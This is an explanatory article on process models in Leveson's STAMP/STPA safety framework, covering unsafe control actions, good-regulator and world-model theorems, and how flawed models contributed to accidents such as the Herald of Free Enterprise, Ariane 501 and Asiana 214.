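# Flawed Process Models as a Cause of Unsafe Control Actions

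## What is a process model, and what makes a control action unsafe?

A process model is a controller's set of assumptions about the thing it controls. The idea comes from control engineering, where the controller may be as simple as a thermostat. Safety engineers also apply it to people and organisations. A pilot has a process model of the aircraft, and an air traffic controller has one of the airspace. When the model stops matching reality, a controller can cause an accident while doing what its designers or its training intended. The captain of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring because he thought the car deck doors were shut, but they were open and the ship capsized.

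Process models are central to STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Most earlier accounts described an accident as a chain of events in which one part fails and the failure spreads. Leveson objected that many modern accidents involve no failed part. STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits that keep a system out of dangerous states. One such limit, or safety constraint, is that a spacecraft's descent engines must stay on until the craft reaches the ground. Engineers use two methods based on STAMP, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in advance and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) to analyse accidents afterwards.

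### The control loop

In a house kept warm by a thermostat, the thermostat is the controller, and the house with its air is the controlled process. The thermostat sends a command, called a control action, to the heater, which carries it out. A sensor sends back the indoor temperature as feedback. The thermostat compares this temperature with the set point, the temperature the householder has chosen, and turns the heater on or off. The loop is meant to hold the temperature near the set point despite disturbances such as open windows and cold nights.

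Each part of the loop takes time. The heater may not respond at once, the rooms warm slowly, and the sensor may take a reading only every few minutes. The thermostat therefore always acts on slightly old information about the house, and it has to allow for delays that no sensor measures.

Leveson takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby four conditions that anyone or anything must meet in order to control a process:

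- **Goal.** The controller must have something to achieve or maintain. For the thermostat this is the set point.
- **Action.** The controller must be able to affect the state of the process. The thermostat does so through the heater.
- **Model.** The controller must be, or contain, a model of the process.
- **Observability.** The controller must be able to find out the state of the process. The thermostat has its sensor.

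In STAMP, the relevant goals are the safety constraints. The model condition is the least obvious of the four because a thermostat might seem only to react to its sensor. Leveson cites Roger Conant and Ashby, who argued for the condition formally in 1970. The model is also easy to confuse with observability. Feedback is the reading that arrives, while the model is what the controller holds between readings and uses to decide. If the sensor fails at noon, the thermostat may keep heating, or keep the heat off, for hours based on the noon temperature.

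### What the model contains

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, holds that every process model, in a machine or in a person's head, must contain the same three types of information: the required relations among the system's variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change from one state to another. In the house, a required relation is that the temperature should not fall below the set point. The current values might be 17 °C indoors, a set point of 20 °C and the heater off. The house might gain two degrees an hour with the heater on and drift towards the outdoor temperature with it off.

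Leveson's own thermostat example has a simpler process model, which contains the current temperature, the set point and perhaps a few laws about how temperature changes. Her example at the other extreme is air traffic control, which needs a model with a great many variables and transitions. The "required relations" in her models include rules as well as facts. For example, her 2004 paper includes the rule that the power must never be on while an access door is open. A process model in this sense includes some of what should be true as well as what is true, so it is less clearly separate from the controller's decision rule than a diagram of the loop suggests.

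In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes the process model more briefly, as containing a controller's beliefs about the current state of the system. The controller bases its control actions on these beliefs. Taken literally, this description leaves out how the process can change. Leveson and Thomas take a much broader view in the STPA handbook (2018), where they ask analysts to consider a controller's beliefs about earlier actions, future states, equipment capabilities, other controllers and the environment.

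The broader version seems more useful, because a thermostat can have the temperature exactly right and still overheat the house if the warming rate in its model is half the true rate. Leveson and Thomas apply the same idea to the tuning of industrial controllers. A common type, the PID controller, computes its output as a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. In their handbook, they treat these three terms as beliefs about how the process behaves. If the beliefs are wrong, the controller may become unstable. For a machine, a "belief" can be just a stored number or a line of program logic.

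Engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model. Someone who supervises an automatic controller needs a model of the process and another of the automation, because the automation also has states and ways of changing. Software that only advises a person needs a process model too. According to Leveson, advice that shapes a person's commands controls the process indirectly. She therefore rejects the argument, which engineers sometimes make, that such software cannot be critical to safety because it issues no commands.

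### Managers and regulators

Control loops form a hierarchy in which an operator controls a machine, a manager controls the operators' work, and a regulator sets limits on the company. Leveson argues that a controller at every level needs a process model. The manager of an oil refinery may need to know how well staff are maintaining the safety equipment, how well trained the workforce is, how closely people follow the safety requirements, and whether those requirements work. The chief executive of the parent company needs less detail about each refinery and a wider view across all of them. No gauge measures these variables, so a manager has to infer them from reports, audits and conversations.

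Engineers developing a system also rely on models, both of the product and of the development process. Leveson's example is the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and the Milstar satellite it was carrying. The software's process model was wrong because someone had made a typing error in the "load tape", a data file the software used to calculate attitude changes. The error went undetected during development partly because the developers had a wrong model of the testing. Each group thought another group was testing the software with the actual load tape, but nobody was.

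Regulators and legislatures are at the top of Leveson's hierarchy. Legislators learn how well their controls work from government reports, hearings, lobbying and accidents. These control loops are slow, and a new standard can take years. The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands shows how limited the feedback at this level can be. In Leveson's analysis, Dutch regulators left companies to identify their own shortcomings, partly because the regulators had limited resources. They checked at annual inspections that the right documented procedures existed and made a few spot checks on their use. Such inspections would give a regulator a much more accurate model of the paperwork than of the plant.

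The company's own hazard analysts also had a wrong model. They believed that the reactor catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactors during a restart. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The operators and designers shared this belief, so they considered a runaway reaction impossible. During a restart after maintenance, the two substances reacted, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The wrong model, and the lack of a display showing how fast the temperature was rising, help explain operator actions that look reckless in hindsight, such as adding heat when there was already too much.

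### Hazards and unsafe control actions

An analyst has to identify the possible losses before deciding which commands are unsafe. Suppose the house has water pipes that can freeze and burst, and a frail person lives in it. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when it coincides with some worst-case environment. The house then has two hazards, an indoor temperature close to freezing and one higher than the occupant can bear. Neither makes a loss certain, since the frost may be brief or a neighbour may visit.

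The definition focuses on what designers can influence. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the wind may carry it to a city or out to sea. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard.

An unsafe control action is one that, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard. Turning on the heater, for example, is harmless in a cold house but dangerous in a heatwave. Engineers would never have included a command that was dangerous in every context. Failing to act also counts, and Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the house and pairs each unsafe action with an error in the thermostat's model that could produce it.

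| How the action is unsafe | What the thermostat does | What is wrong in its model |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | Leaves the heater off while the house nears freezing | The stored temperature is 20 °C, a reading from before the sensor died |
| The controller provides it | Turns the heater on when the house is already dangerously hot | The stored temperature is 12 °C, because the sensor sits in a cold draught |
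| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Turns the heater on only after the pipes have begun to freeze | The stored rate of cooling is one degree an hour, but a window is open and the true rate is four |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Turns the heater off while the far rooms are still near freezing | The model treats the whole house as warm, because the sensor is beside the heater |

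In the third case, the thermostat's value for the temperature is always correct, but its model of how the house changes is wrong. This is another reason not to treat a process model as only a record of the current state.

The second type also covers commands that are right in kind but wrong in amount or direction, such as too little braking on a landing aircraft, or braking on one side only. The fourth type applies only to commands that have a duration. If the thermostat sends separate "on" and "off" commands, stopping too soon means sending "off" too early, which belongs to the third type. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", and they do seem to cover the options, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its length.

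The handbook adds two rules that prevent common mistakes. First, an unsafe control action stays on the list even if there is a safeguard against it. The house might have a frost alarm, but the alarm might fail, and designers would want the thermostat to behave properly in any case. Second, the context must describe the true state of the process, not the controller's belief about it. "The thermostat turns the heater on while the house is above 35 °C" describes an unsafe control action. "The thermostat turns the heater on because its model wrongly shows the house as cold" mixes the action with one of its possible causes, and an analyst who writes it that way may never look for the others.

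### A wrong model or a wrong rule

The most important of those other causes is a flawed control algorithm, the rule or procedure by which the controller chooses an action, given its process model. For a person, it may be a written procedure or a habit. In her 2026 paper, as in her earlier work, Leveson distinguishes accidents caused by a flawed algorithm or flawed human decision-making from accidents caused by a process model that does not match the real state.

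Mars Polar Lander is her standard example of a wrong model. As Leveson and Thomas tell it, the software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft landed, and it relied on very sensitive sensors in the landing legs. Those sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The shutdown rule was correct, but the software wrongly registered a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface.

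An accident at a chemical reactor in England, described in Leveson's 2004 paper, is an example of a wrong rule. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. When a signal reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze its controls, just after catalyst had entered the reactor and just as it was starting to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere. Leveson's account contains no false reading, so better sensors would not have helped. Her remedy is to require the software to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

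An accident can happen without either flaw. The controller can break down, or a higher controller can give it an unsafe instruction. A thermostat can also send the right command to a heater that fails to light, and the house then freezes without any unsafe control action.

Even Leveson's own work does not always clearly separate flaws in the process model from flaws in the control algorithm. The handbook describes an automatic brake controller that does not brake a landing aircraft because it assumes that an earlier brake command succeeded and the aircraft is already slowing. Leveson and Thomas classify this as a flawed algorithm, though it could just as easily be called an incorrect process model of the aircraft's state. Leveson's book calls a process model incomplete if it fails to define appropriate behaviour for every state, and by that standard the reactor computer had a model flaw too.

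A workable test is to ask what the same controller would have done with accurate information. The brake controller would have braked, so the error was in its model. The reactor computer would still have frozen the water valve, because its instructions required this after any fault.

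## Does a controller have to contain a model of what it controls?

Leveson's claim that every controller needs a process model rests partly on a mathematical theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby wrote that engineers had treated model-making as optional and that their theorem showed it to be necessary. According to their abstract, any regulator (their word for a controller) that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match one to one. Their proof supports a much weaker claim. Later theorems come closer to the claim in the abstract, but each has conditions that many real controllers do not meet.

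### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random. R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. The regulator sees S and follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by the Shannon entropy of Z, in bits:

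H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z))

The entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose a thermostat decides each evening whether to run the heater overnight. Half of all nights are freezing, a quarter are mild and a quarter are warm.

| Night | Probability | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 1/2 | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
| Mild | 1/4 | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
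| Warm | 1/4 | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |

If the thermostat heats the house only on freezing nights, the house is always comfortable and the entropy is 0. If it mistakes mild nights for freezing ones, the house is uncomfortable one night in four. The entropy is then ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4, or about 0.81 bits.

The main step in the proof is a lemma that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, all the actions it might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. If the thermostat tosses a coin on mild nights, for example, the house is uncomfortable one night in eight, and the entropy is about 0.54 bits. Always leaving the heater off on mild nights would lower the entropy, because it would make "comfortable", already the more likely outcome overall, even more likely. A similar change improves any regulator that chooses at random between actions with different outcomes, so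 no such regulator can be optimal.

The lemma still allows a regulator to choose randomly between actions that have the same outcome. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. The remaining regulators take exactly one action in each state of the system, so R is a function of S. They call this function a model of the system.

This is a very weak notion of a model. The thermostat does the same thing on mild and warm nights, so nobody could tell from its actions which kind of night it was. Its policy is a function of the state but is not isomorphic with the weather.

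### Objections to the theorem

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that two blog posts had already found a gap between the title of Conant and Ashby's paper and its proof. The mathematician John Baez wrote one in 2016, and the agent theorist John Wentworth wrote the other in 2021. The theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. For example, it doesn't cover a thermostat that picks at random between two identical heaters, even though that thermostat controls the temperature perfectly well.

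Low entropy is also a poor definition of good control. Suppose the thermostat gets every night wrong, leaving the heater off on freezing nights and running it on all the others. The house is then always uncomfortable, so the entropy is 0 and the thermostat counts as a good regulator. A commenter on the January 2025 post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* made the related objection that minimising entropy does not specify what the outcome should be. The author replied that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal but not sufficient.

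*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of S, so a device that merely copied its input to its output could count as a model. This matters for STAMP because a regulator that always sees the process never has to remember or infer anything between readings.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first lets the regulator see only some data, X, from which it can estimate S. Instead of minimizing entropy, the regulator now maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If two values of X imply the same probabilities for S, the regulator faces the same decision, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities from X and then chosen its response from those alone.

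This result describes only behaviour. A lookup table could produce the same actions without calculating any probabilities. To show that a regulator must store a model, Wentworth supposes that information arrives in two rounds. The regulator receives X, keeps a summary of it, and later receives further information that determines which task it has to do. It then acts on the summary and the later information. He proves that the summary must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for S given X, provided that four conditions hold:

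- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to keep some of it.
- Storage is costly, so the summary contains as little as optimal decisions allow.
- The later tasks are varied enough that, whenever two readings imply different probabilities for S, the best action differs in at least one task.

Suppose the evening forecast gives the thermostat either a 60% or a 90% chance of frost. If its only task is to heat the house when frost is more likely than not, it can store just the instruction "heat". But a later message might say that the occupant is away, in which case heating is worth the fuel only if the chance of frost exceeds 75%. The thermostat then has to store which forecast it received. If the possible messages cover every threshold, it has to store the exact probability.

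A pilot who reads the instruments before knowing which manoeuvre will be needed is in a similar position. But pilots do not make optimal decisions, and a computer with plenty of memory can keep a complete log of its readings instead of a compact summary. Wentworth's theorem therefore does not show that either must hold a model in his sense.

### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues drop the requirements of optimality and simplicity and ask when an outside observer can consistently describe a controller as having beliefs. In their framework, the controller takes an action at each step that depends on its internal state, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new state. The observer specifies which combinations of controller state and process state are acceptable. The controller is a good regulator if some of the acceptable combinations form a set that the system never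 leaves once inside.

For example, suppose a thermostat's only internal state is whether the heater is on or off. The house warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. The system then cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. The observer can treat each internal state as a belief that the house is at one of the temperatures that occur with it: 19 or 20 °C for "on", and 20 or 21 °C for "off".

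These beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who knew that the house was at 19 or 20 °C with the heater on would expect it to reach 20 or 21 °C. After a reading of 21 °C, they would know that it had reached 21 °C, and the thermostat does then enter the state whose belief includes that temperature. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can describe every good regulator in this way, provided the system moves in discrete steps without randomness.

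This generality means that the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which keeps a door open and has only one state. An observer can interpret the doorstop as believing that the door is somewhere acceptable, but this belief never changes. A detective eliminating suspects is at the other extreme, because the detective's state changes in detail with the evidence. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this conclusion because a trivial model gives the designer nothing to build.

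They also regard the model as partly the observer's choice. One system can have many valid interpretations, and choosing the correct one may require facts from outside it, such as the designer's intentions. The model an observer attributes to a system can also be wrong. If someone leaves a window open, the house may fall to 17 °C while the heater is on. An observer who still interprets the "on" state as "19 or 20 °C" will say the thermostat has a false belief. This is close to what Leveson calls a flawed process model, but the flaw exists only relative to the observer's interpretation of the state.

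### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more concrete result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Let y be the difference between the indoor temperature and the set point, u the heating or cooling that the controller supplies, and d the effect of a steady draught. Suppose that the temperature changes each hour at the rate

y′ = −y + u + d

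With a draught of d = −2 and no control, the house settles two degrees below the set point.

A proportional controller responds in proportion to the current error, so u = −Ky. The temperature settles when y′ = 0, which gives y = d/(1+K). The house stays 0.5 degrees too cold with K = 3 and 0.2 degrees too cold with K = 9. Raising K shrinks the error but never removes it, because this controller supplies heat only while the house is too cold.

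An integral controller also stores a number, z, that accumulates the error over time. Its rule is u = −Ky − z, and z changes at the rate z′ = ky, where k is positive. z keeps changing as long as there is any error, so the system can settle only when y = 0. At that point z must equal d, so the controller has stored the exact strength of the draught without measuring it.

Francis and Wonham's principle generalises this example for linear systems. If a feedback controller removes the error completely, and still does so when the process differs slightly from what its designers assumed, it must contain a copy of the mechanism that generates the disturbance. To cancel a constant draught, the controller needs a stored constant. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours, it needs an oscillator with a 24-hour period. An integral controller lacks the mechanism to cancel a draught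 that keeps getting stronger. If d falls by 0.5 every hour and k = 2, the house stays a quarter of a degree too cold, because z can keep pace with the draught only while an error remains.

This is the clearest case of a necessary model, but the model covers only the draught, not the whole house. The controller has no variable for the house's own tendency to return to the set point (the −y term). The beliefs that Leveson and Thomas find in a controller's tuning help fill this gap.

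Suppose the proportional controller has K = 3, there is no draught, and the controller holds its output constant between readings. With a reading every six minutes, an error of one degree soon dies away. With only one reading an hour, the same error becomes about 1.5 degrees in the opposite direction after an hour, then 2.3 degrees in the original direction, and it keeps growing. Whoever chose K = 3 must have assumed frequent readings. The controller does not store this assumption as a fact, so calling it the controller's belief is an interpretation of the kind that Virgo and colleagues describe. The interpretation is still useful because it directs an analyst to an assumption that someone made and that can be checked.

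### Controllers with many goals

Pilots and general-purpose robots have to reach many different goals, often in several steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied whether such a controller, which they call an agent, needs a model. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. In Leveson's terms, this is the part of a process model that covers how the process can change.

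Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The transition probabilities stay fixed over time, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always has at least two actions. A goal consists of up to n sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

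The proof works out what the agent has learned by giving it choices. Suppose a heater fails to light on one attempt in ten. The agent has to choose between two goals: light the heater ten times with at most k failures, or do so with more than k failures. Its first action commits it to one of them. When k = 0, the chance of success is 35% for the first goal and 65% for the second, so a competent agent chooses the second. When k = 1, the first goal has a 74% chance and the agent switches to it. The switch at one failure in ten attempts shows that the agent's behaviour reflects a failure rate of about 10%. By repeating this for every action and state, Richens and colleagues can reconstruct the whole world model from the agent's choices alone. They prove that the error is at most

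√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. It shrinks much more slowly relative to P when P is small. The table shows the largest possible error for an agent that handles goals with 101 sub-goals at a maximum failure rate of 10%.

| True probability P | Largest possible error | Error as a share of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
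| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% |

If a heater valve sticks open one time in a hundred, this agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions while making choices consistent with a valve that never sticks. The same is true of any transition with a probability below about 2%. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the theorem guarantees an error smaller than that probability only if the agent can handle goals with more than 2,200 sub-goals. Some agents may know more than their choices reveal, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Richens and colleagues note that an agent need not learn every rare transition. This is a serious gap for safety because accidents often involve rare transitions.

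The theorem also does not apply to agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. A simple thermostat seems closer to this kind of agent than to a pilot.

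Richens and colleagues tested their method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. Their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on the theorem's strict limit on failure, although the environment was tiny.

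They are more critical of Conant and Ashby, arguing that a deterministic policy is no real evidence of a model because it could assign the same action to every state. Their own theorem avoids this objection because it recovers the actual probabilities. However, it shows only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Their assumption that the agent sees everything is unrealistic for most controllers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and may choose at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or choice could otherwise qualify without revealing anything. The guarantee is also weaker. For the agent in the table and a transition with a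 probability of 0.001, the largest possible error rises from about 0.005 to 0.037.

Under this extension, the agent must know the probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can move at random until it happens to reach the right states, and it may achieve a goal without ever knowing it. It only needs to know which goal is likelier to succeed. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Real controllers have to act in time and on what they can see, so the extension is weaker evidence that they need a model than its title suggests.

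### What STAMP can take from the theorems

None of these theorems shows that every controller needs a process model with all the contents Leveson lists, or that a flawed model causes accidents. They describe controllers that succeed, and even if success required an accurate model, a failure could still come from a wrong rule, as it did at the English chemical reactor.

It seems better to treat the process model as a way of describing controllers, and to judge it by how much it helps an analyst. It helps very little with a spring-loaded relief valve, because the analyst can just ask at what pressure the valve opens. It helps much more when the controller's internal state changes with the process and the controller has to choose between many possible actions. The analyst can then ask which stored value, assumption or expectation led to the action, and look for evidence of it in the software,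 the training or the design records.

The work of Richens and colleagues gives some reason to expect that a controller that handles many long tasks well has a substantial model. Applying this result to a pilot or an air traffic controller means extrapolating from a small and idealised setting, and only experiments can show how accurate the models of particular AI agents are. The theorem also gives engineers a reason not to infer too much from a good operating record, because a controller can perform well for years without learning what happens in a rare state. Its designers or trainers may have to supply that part of the model.

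## How does a controller's model come to differ from reality?

Leveson and Thomas's handbook lists four reasons a process model may not match reality. The controller may receive wrong feedback, the controller may misread or ignore correct feedback, the feedback may arrive late or not at all, or the system may have no means of providing it. All four concern feedback, but a model can also be wrong before any feedback arrives.

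### Wrong from the start

The Titan/Centaur rocket took off from Cape Canaveral on 30 April 1999 with a faulty load tape. An engineer had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 for a constant in the filter that smoothed the measured roll rate, and the filter therefore reduced the measured rate to practically zero. The sensors measured the roll correctly, but the software acted as if the Centaur, the rocket's upper stage, were not rolling. The software lost control of the Centaur, which left the satellite in a useless orbit.

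More feedback of the same kind would not have corrected this model, because the error was in how the software interpreted feedback. Someone had to notice the wrong number, but the testers ran their simulations with stand-in values instead of the values on the tape. According to Aviation Week's *Titan IV Flaws*, the accident investigation highlighted the need for better software quality control and testing.

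A model can also start out correct and become wrong when the process changes. At Moerdijk, the belief that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene was true of the original catalyst but not of the later one. A learned system has a similar problem when conditions move away from those in its training data.

### Missing feedback

The *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, after water came in through its open bow doors. The accident killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a summary by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and the bridge had no light or alarm to show their position.

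The captain depended on his crew to tell him if something was wrong. UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* explains that the chief officer reported nothing to him, and that the company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors. The ship's previous captains had used the same system. Under it, the captain took the absence of a report to mean that the doors were shut, but he would also have received no report if nobody had checked them. An indicator light would have shown him whether the doors were shut, as long as it sensed the doors themselves and not just the command to close them.

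Crew members had asked for such indicators. *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* (Los Angeles Times) reports that management rejected one request with the note "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" The company had also not responded to five earlier sailings with open doors. Management knew of some of them, according to the UK P&I Club, but did not tell the captains of its other ferries. The managers therefore ignored evidence that the system was unreliable, while the captain could not see the doors and had not been warned that crews sometimes left them open.

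### Wrong feedback

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli test lander on Mars on 19 October 2016. According to ESA's inquiry, the lander swung so fast when its parachute opened that it exceeded the range of its rotation sensor, which gave its maximum reading for about a second. The software used this maximum as the true rate when it added up the rotation, so its estimate of the lander's attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees and its model had the lander almost upside down.

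The error then made the altitude estimate wrong. A radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical to get a height. The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres would become a height of −3.6 kilometres. The software had no check to reject a height below the ground. With the lander still about 3.7 kilometres up, the software released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters for only a few seconds and switched on equipment meant for use after landing.

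One second of false rotation data did so much damage because the software calculated the attitude as a running total. A false rotation rate stays in that total until an independent measurement corrects it, whereas a thermostat replaces a false temperature with its next correct reading. Designers therefore need to know which variables a controller measures anew each time and which it calculates as running totals.

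### Correct feedback that the controller misreads

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. Both guidance units ran this software and shut down.

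The active unit then sent the main computer a diagnostic message that accurately reported a fault. The computer read the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart.

Even if Ariane 501's computer had read the guidance unit's message correctly, the rocket might still have been lost, because the computer would have had no attitude data. The Lions board noted that the guidance units could have kept sending their best estimates of attitude instead of shutting down. The failure therefore involved both a misreading and a loss of feedback.

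The loss of Mars Polar Lander is harder to classify. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson says the software misinterpreted sensor noise as an indication of landing. But the sensors in the lander's legs worked as designed, responding to the movement of the legs as they unfolded. The review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could only call this misinterpretation the most probable cause, since the lander sent no data during its descent.

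In the board's reconstruction, the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the software stored the brief signal as a landing. It first used this value when it began checking for touchdown at about 40 metres, and it shut the engines down at once. Clearing the value when the checks began would have avoided the accident, so the software's process model was wrong partly because the software kept the value for too long.

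### Late feedback

Even correct information is out of date by the time a controller uses it. If nothing else is wrong, the resulting error has a simple limit:

error ≤ age of the information × fastest rate of change

If a controller uses a position that is 0.5 seconds old for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, that position may be wrong by 10 metres. If two cars are driving towards each other at that speed and both positions are 0.5 seconds old, the error in the gap between them may be 20 metres.

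The age of a reading is counted from when the sensor takes it, not from when it reaches the controller. Suppose a sensor measures the position of a car travelling at 20 metres per second once a second, and each reading takes half a second to arrive. Just before a new reading arrives, the controller is using one that is 1.5 seconds old, so its error may be 30 metres. Designers can also use the formula to find the maximum acceptable age. If the position must be correct to within 2 metres at this speed, the information can never be more than 0.1 seconds old.

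If a controller knows the car's speed, it can reduce the error from an old position measurement by adding the distance the car should have covered since then. The remaining error comes from changes in speed and is at most half the greatest acceleration times the square of the measurement's age. For a car that may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, this is 1 metre after half a second and 9 metres after 1.5 seconds. Prediction therefore helps much less as the measurement gets older, and it works only if the controller has the correct age and speed.

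A pilot's model of the weather can be wrong because a radar image is older than the cockpit display indicates. In 2012, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued a warning about this problem, citing fatal accidents. The displayed age counted from when the provider assembled the image from many radar scans, and the oldest scans could be 15 to 20 minutes older than that. A storm moving at 30 knots travels 10 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a pilot who trusted the displayed age could fly into a storm that the screen showed at a safe distance.

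### Mode confusion

Many automatic systems have modes, which are settings that change how the system behaves or what a command does. Mode confusion happens when a person is wrong about which mode is active or what it does. The person may know the state of the aircraft or plant and still be wrong about the automation.

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall in front of the runway while approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. The NTSB found that the aircraft was too high during the approach, and that the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to a preselected altitude. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was at about 1,600 feet, so the automation began a climb.

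The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In response, the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the chosen speed, changed to a "hold" mode, which leaves the levers where they are. The pilot thought the autothrottle was still protecting the speed. The target was 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103 knots before the crew's attempt to climb away could take effect.

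The pilot's model had two errors. He did not know that the autothrottle was in hold mode, and he did not properly understand how the autopilot and the autothrottle worked together. Looking at the mode display, which showed the change, might have corrected the first error but would not have corrected the second, because the word "hold" does not indicate that nothing is controlling the speed. The NTSB said that inadequate descriptions of these systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had made a mode error more likely.

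Mode confusion does not fully explain the accident, however. The airspeed indicator was working, and the pilots would have seen the danger if they had looked at it, whatever they believed about the autothrottle. The NTSB's probable cause also included the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing, and the agency listed fatigue as a contributing factor. But pilots who mistakenly believe the automation is controlling the speed have less reason to check it, so the wrong model may also have contributed to the poor monitoring.

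### Turning the routes into loss scenarios

To find these mismatches in advance, engineers using STPA start with an unsafe control action and work out a loss scenario, which explains how the action could happen. Leveson and Thomas's main example is again the automatic brake controller (autobrake), which fails to brake during the landing roll even though it is armed.

If an autobrake could fail to brake a moving aircraft, the analyst first asks what error in its process model would explain the failure. One possibility is that the model shows the aircraft as already stopped. The analyst then asks what could cause this error. The autobrake estimates the aircraft's movement partly from wheel speed. On a slippery runway, a wheel can lock and slide until the anti-skid system releases the brake and lets it turn again. Measured wheel speed may therefore be zero for a moment while the aircraft is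 moving fast. If the software treats this as a stop, it will not brake. Every component has worked as its designers specified, so a search for broken parts could easily miss the scenario.

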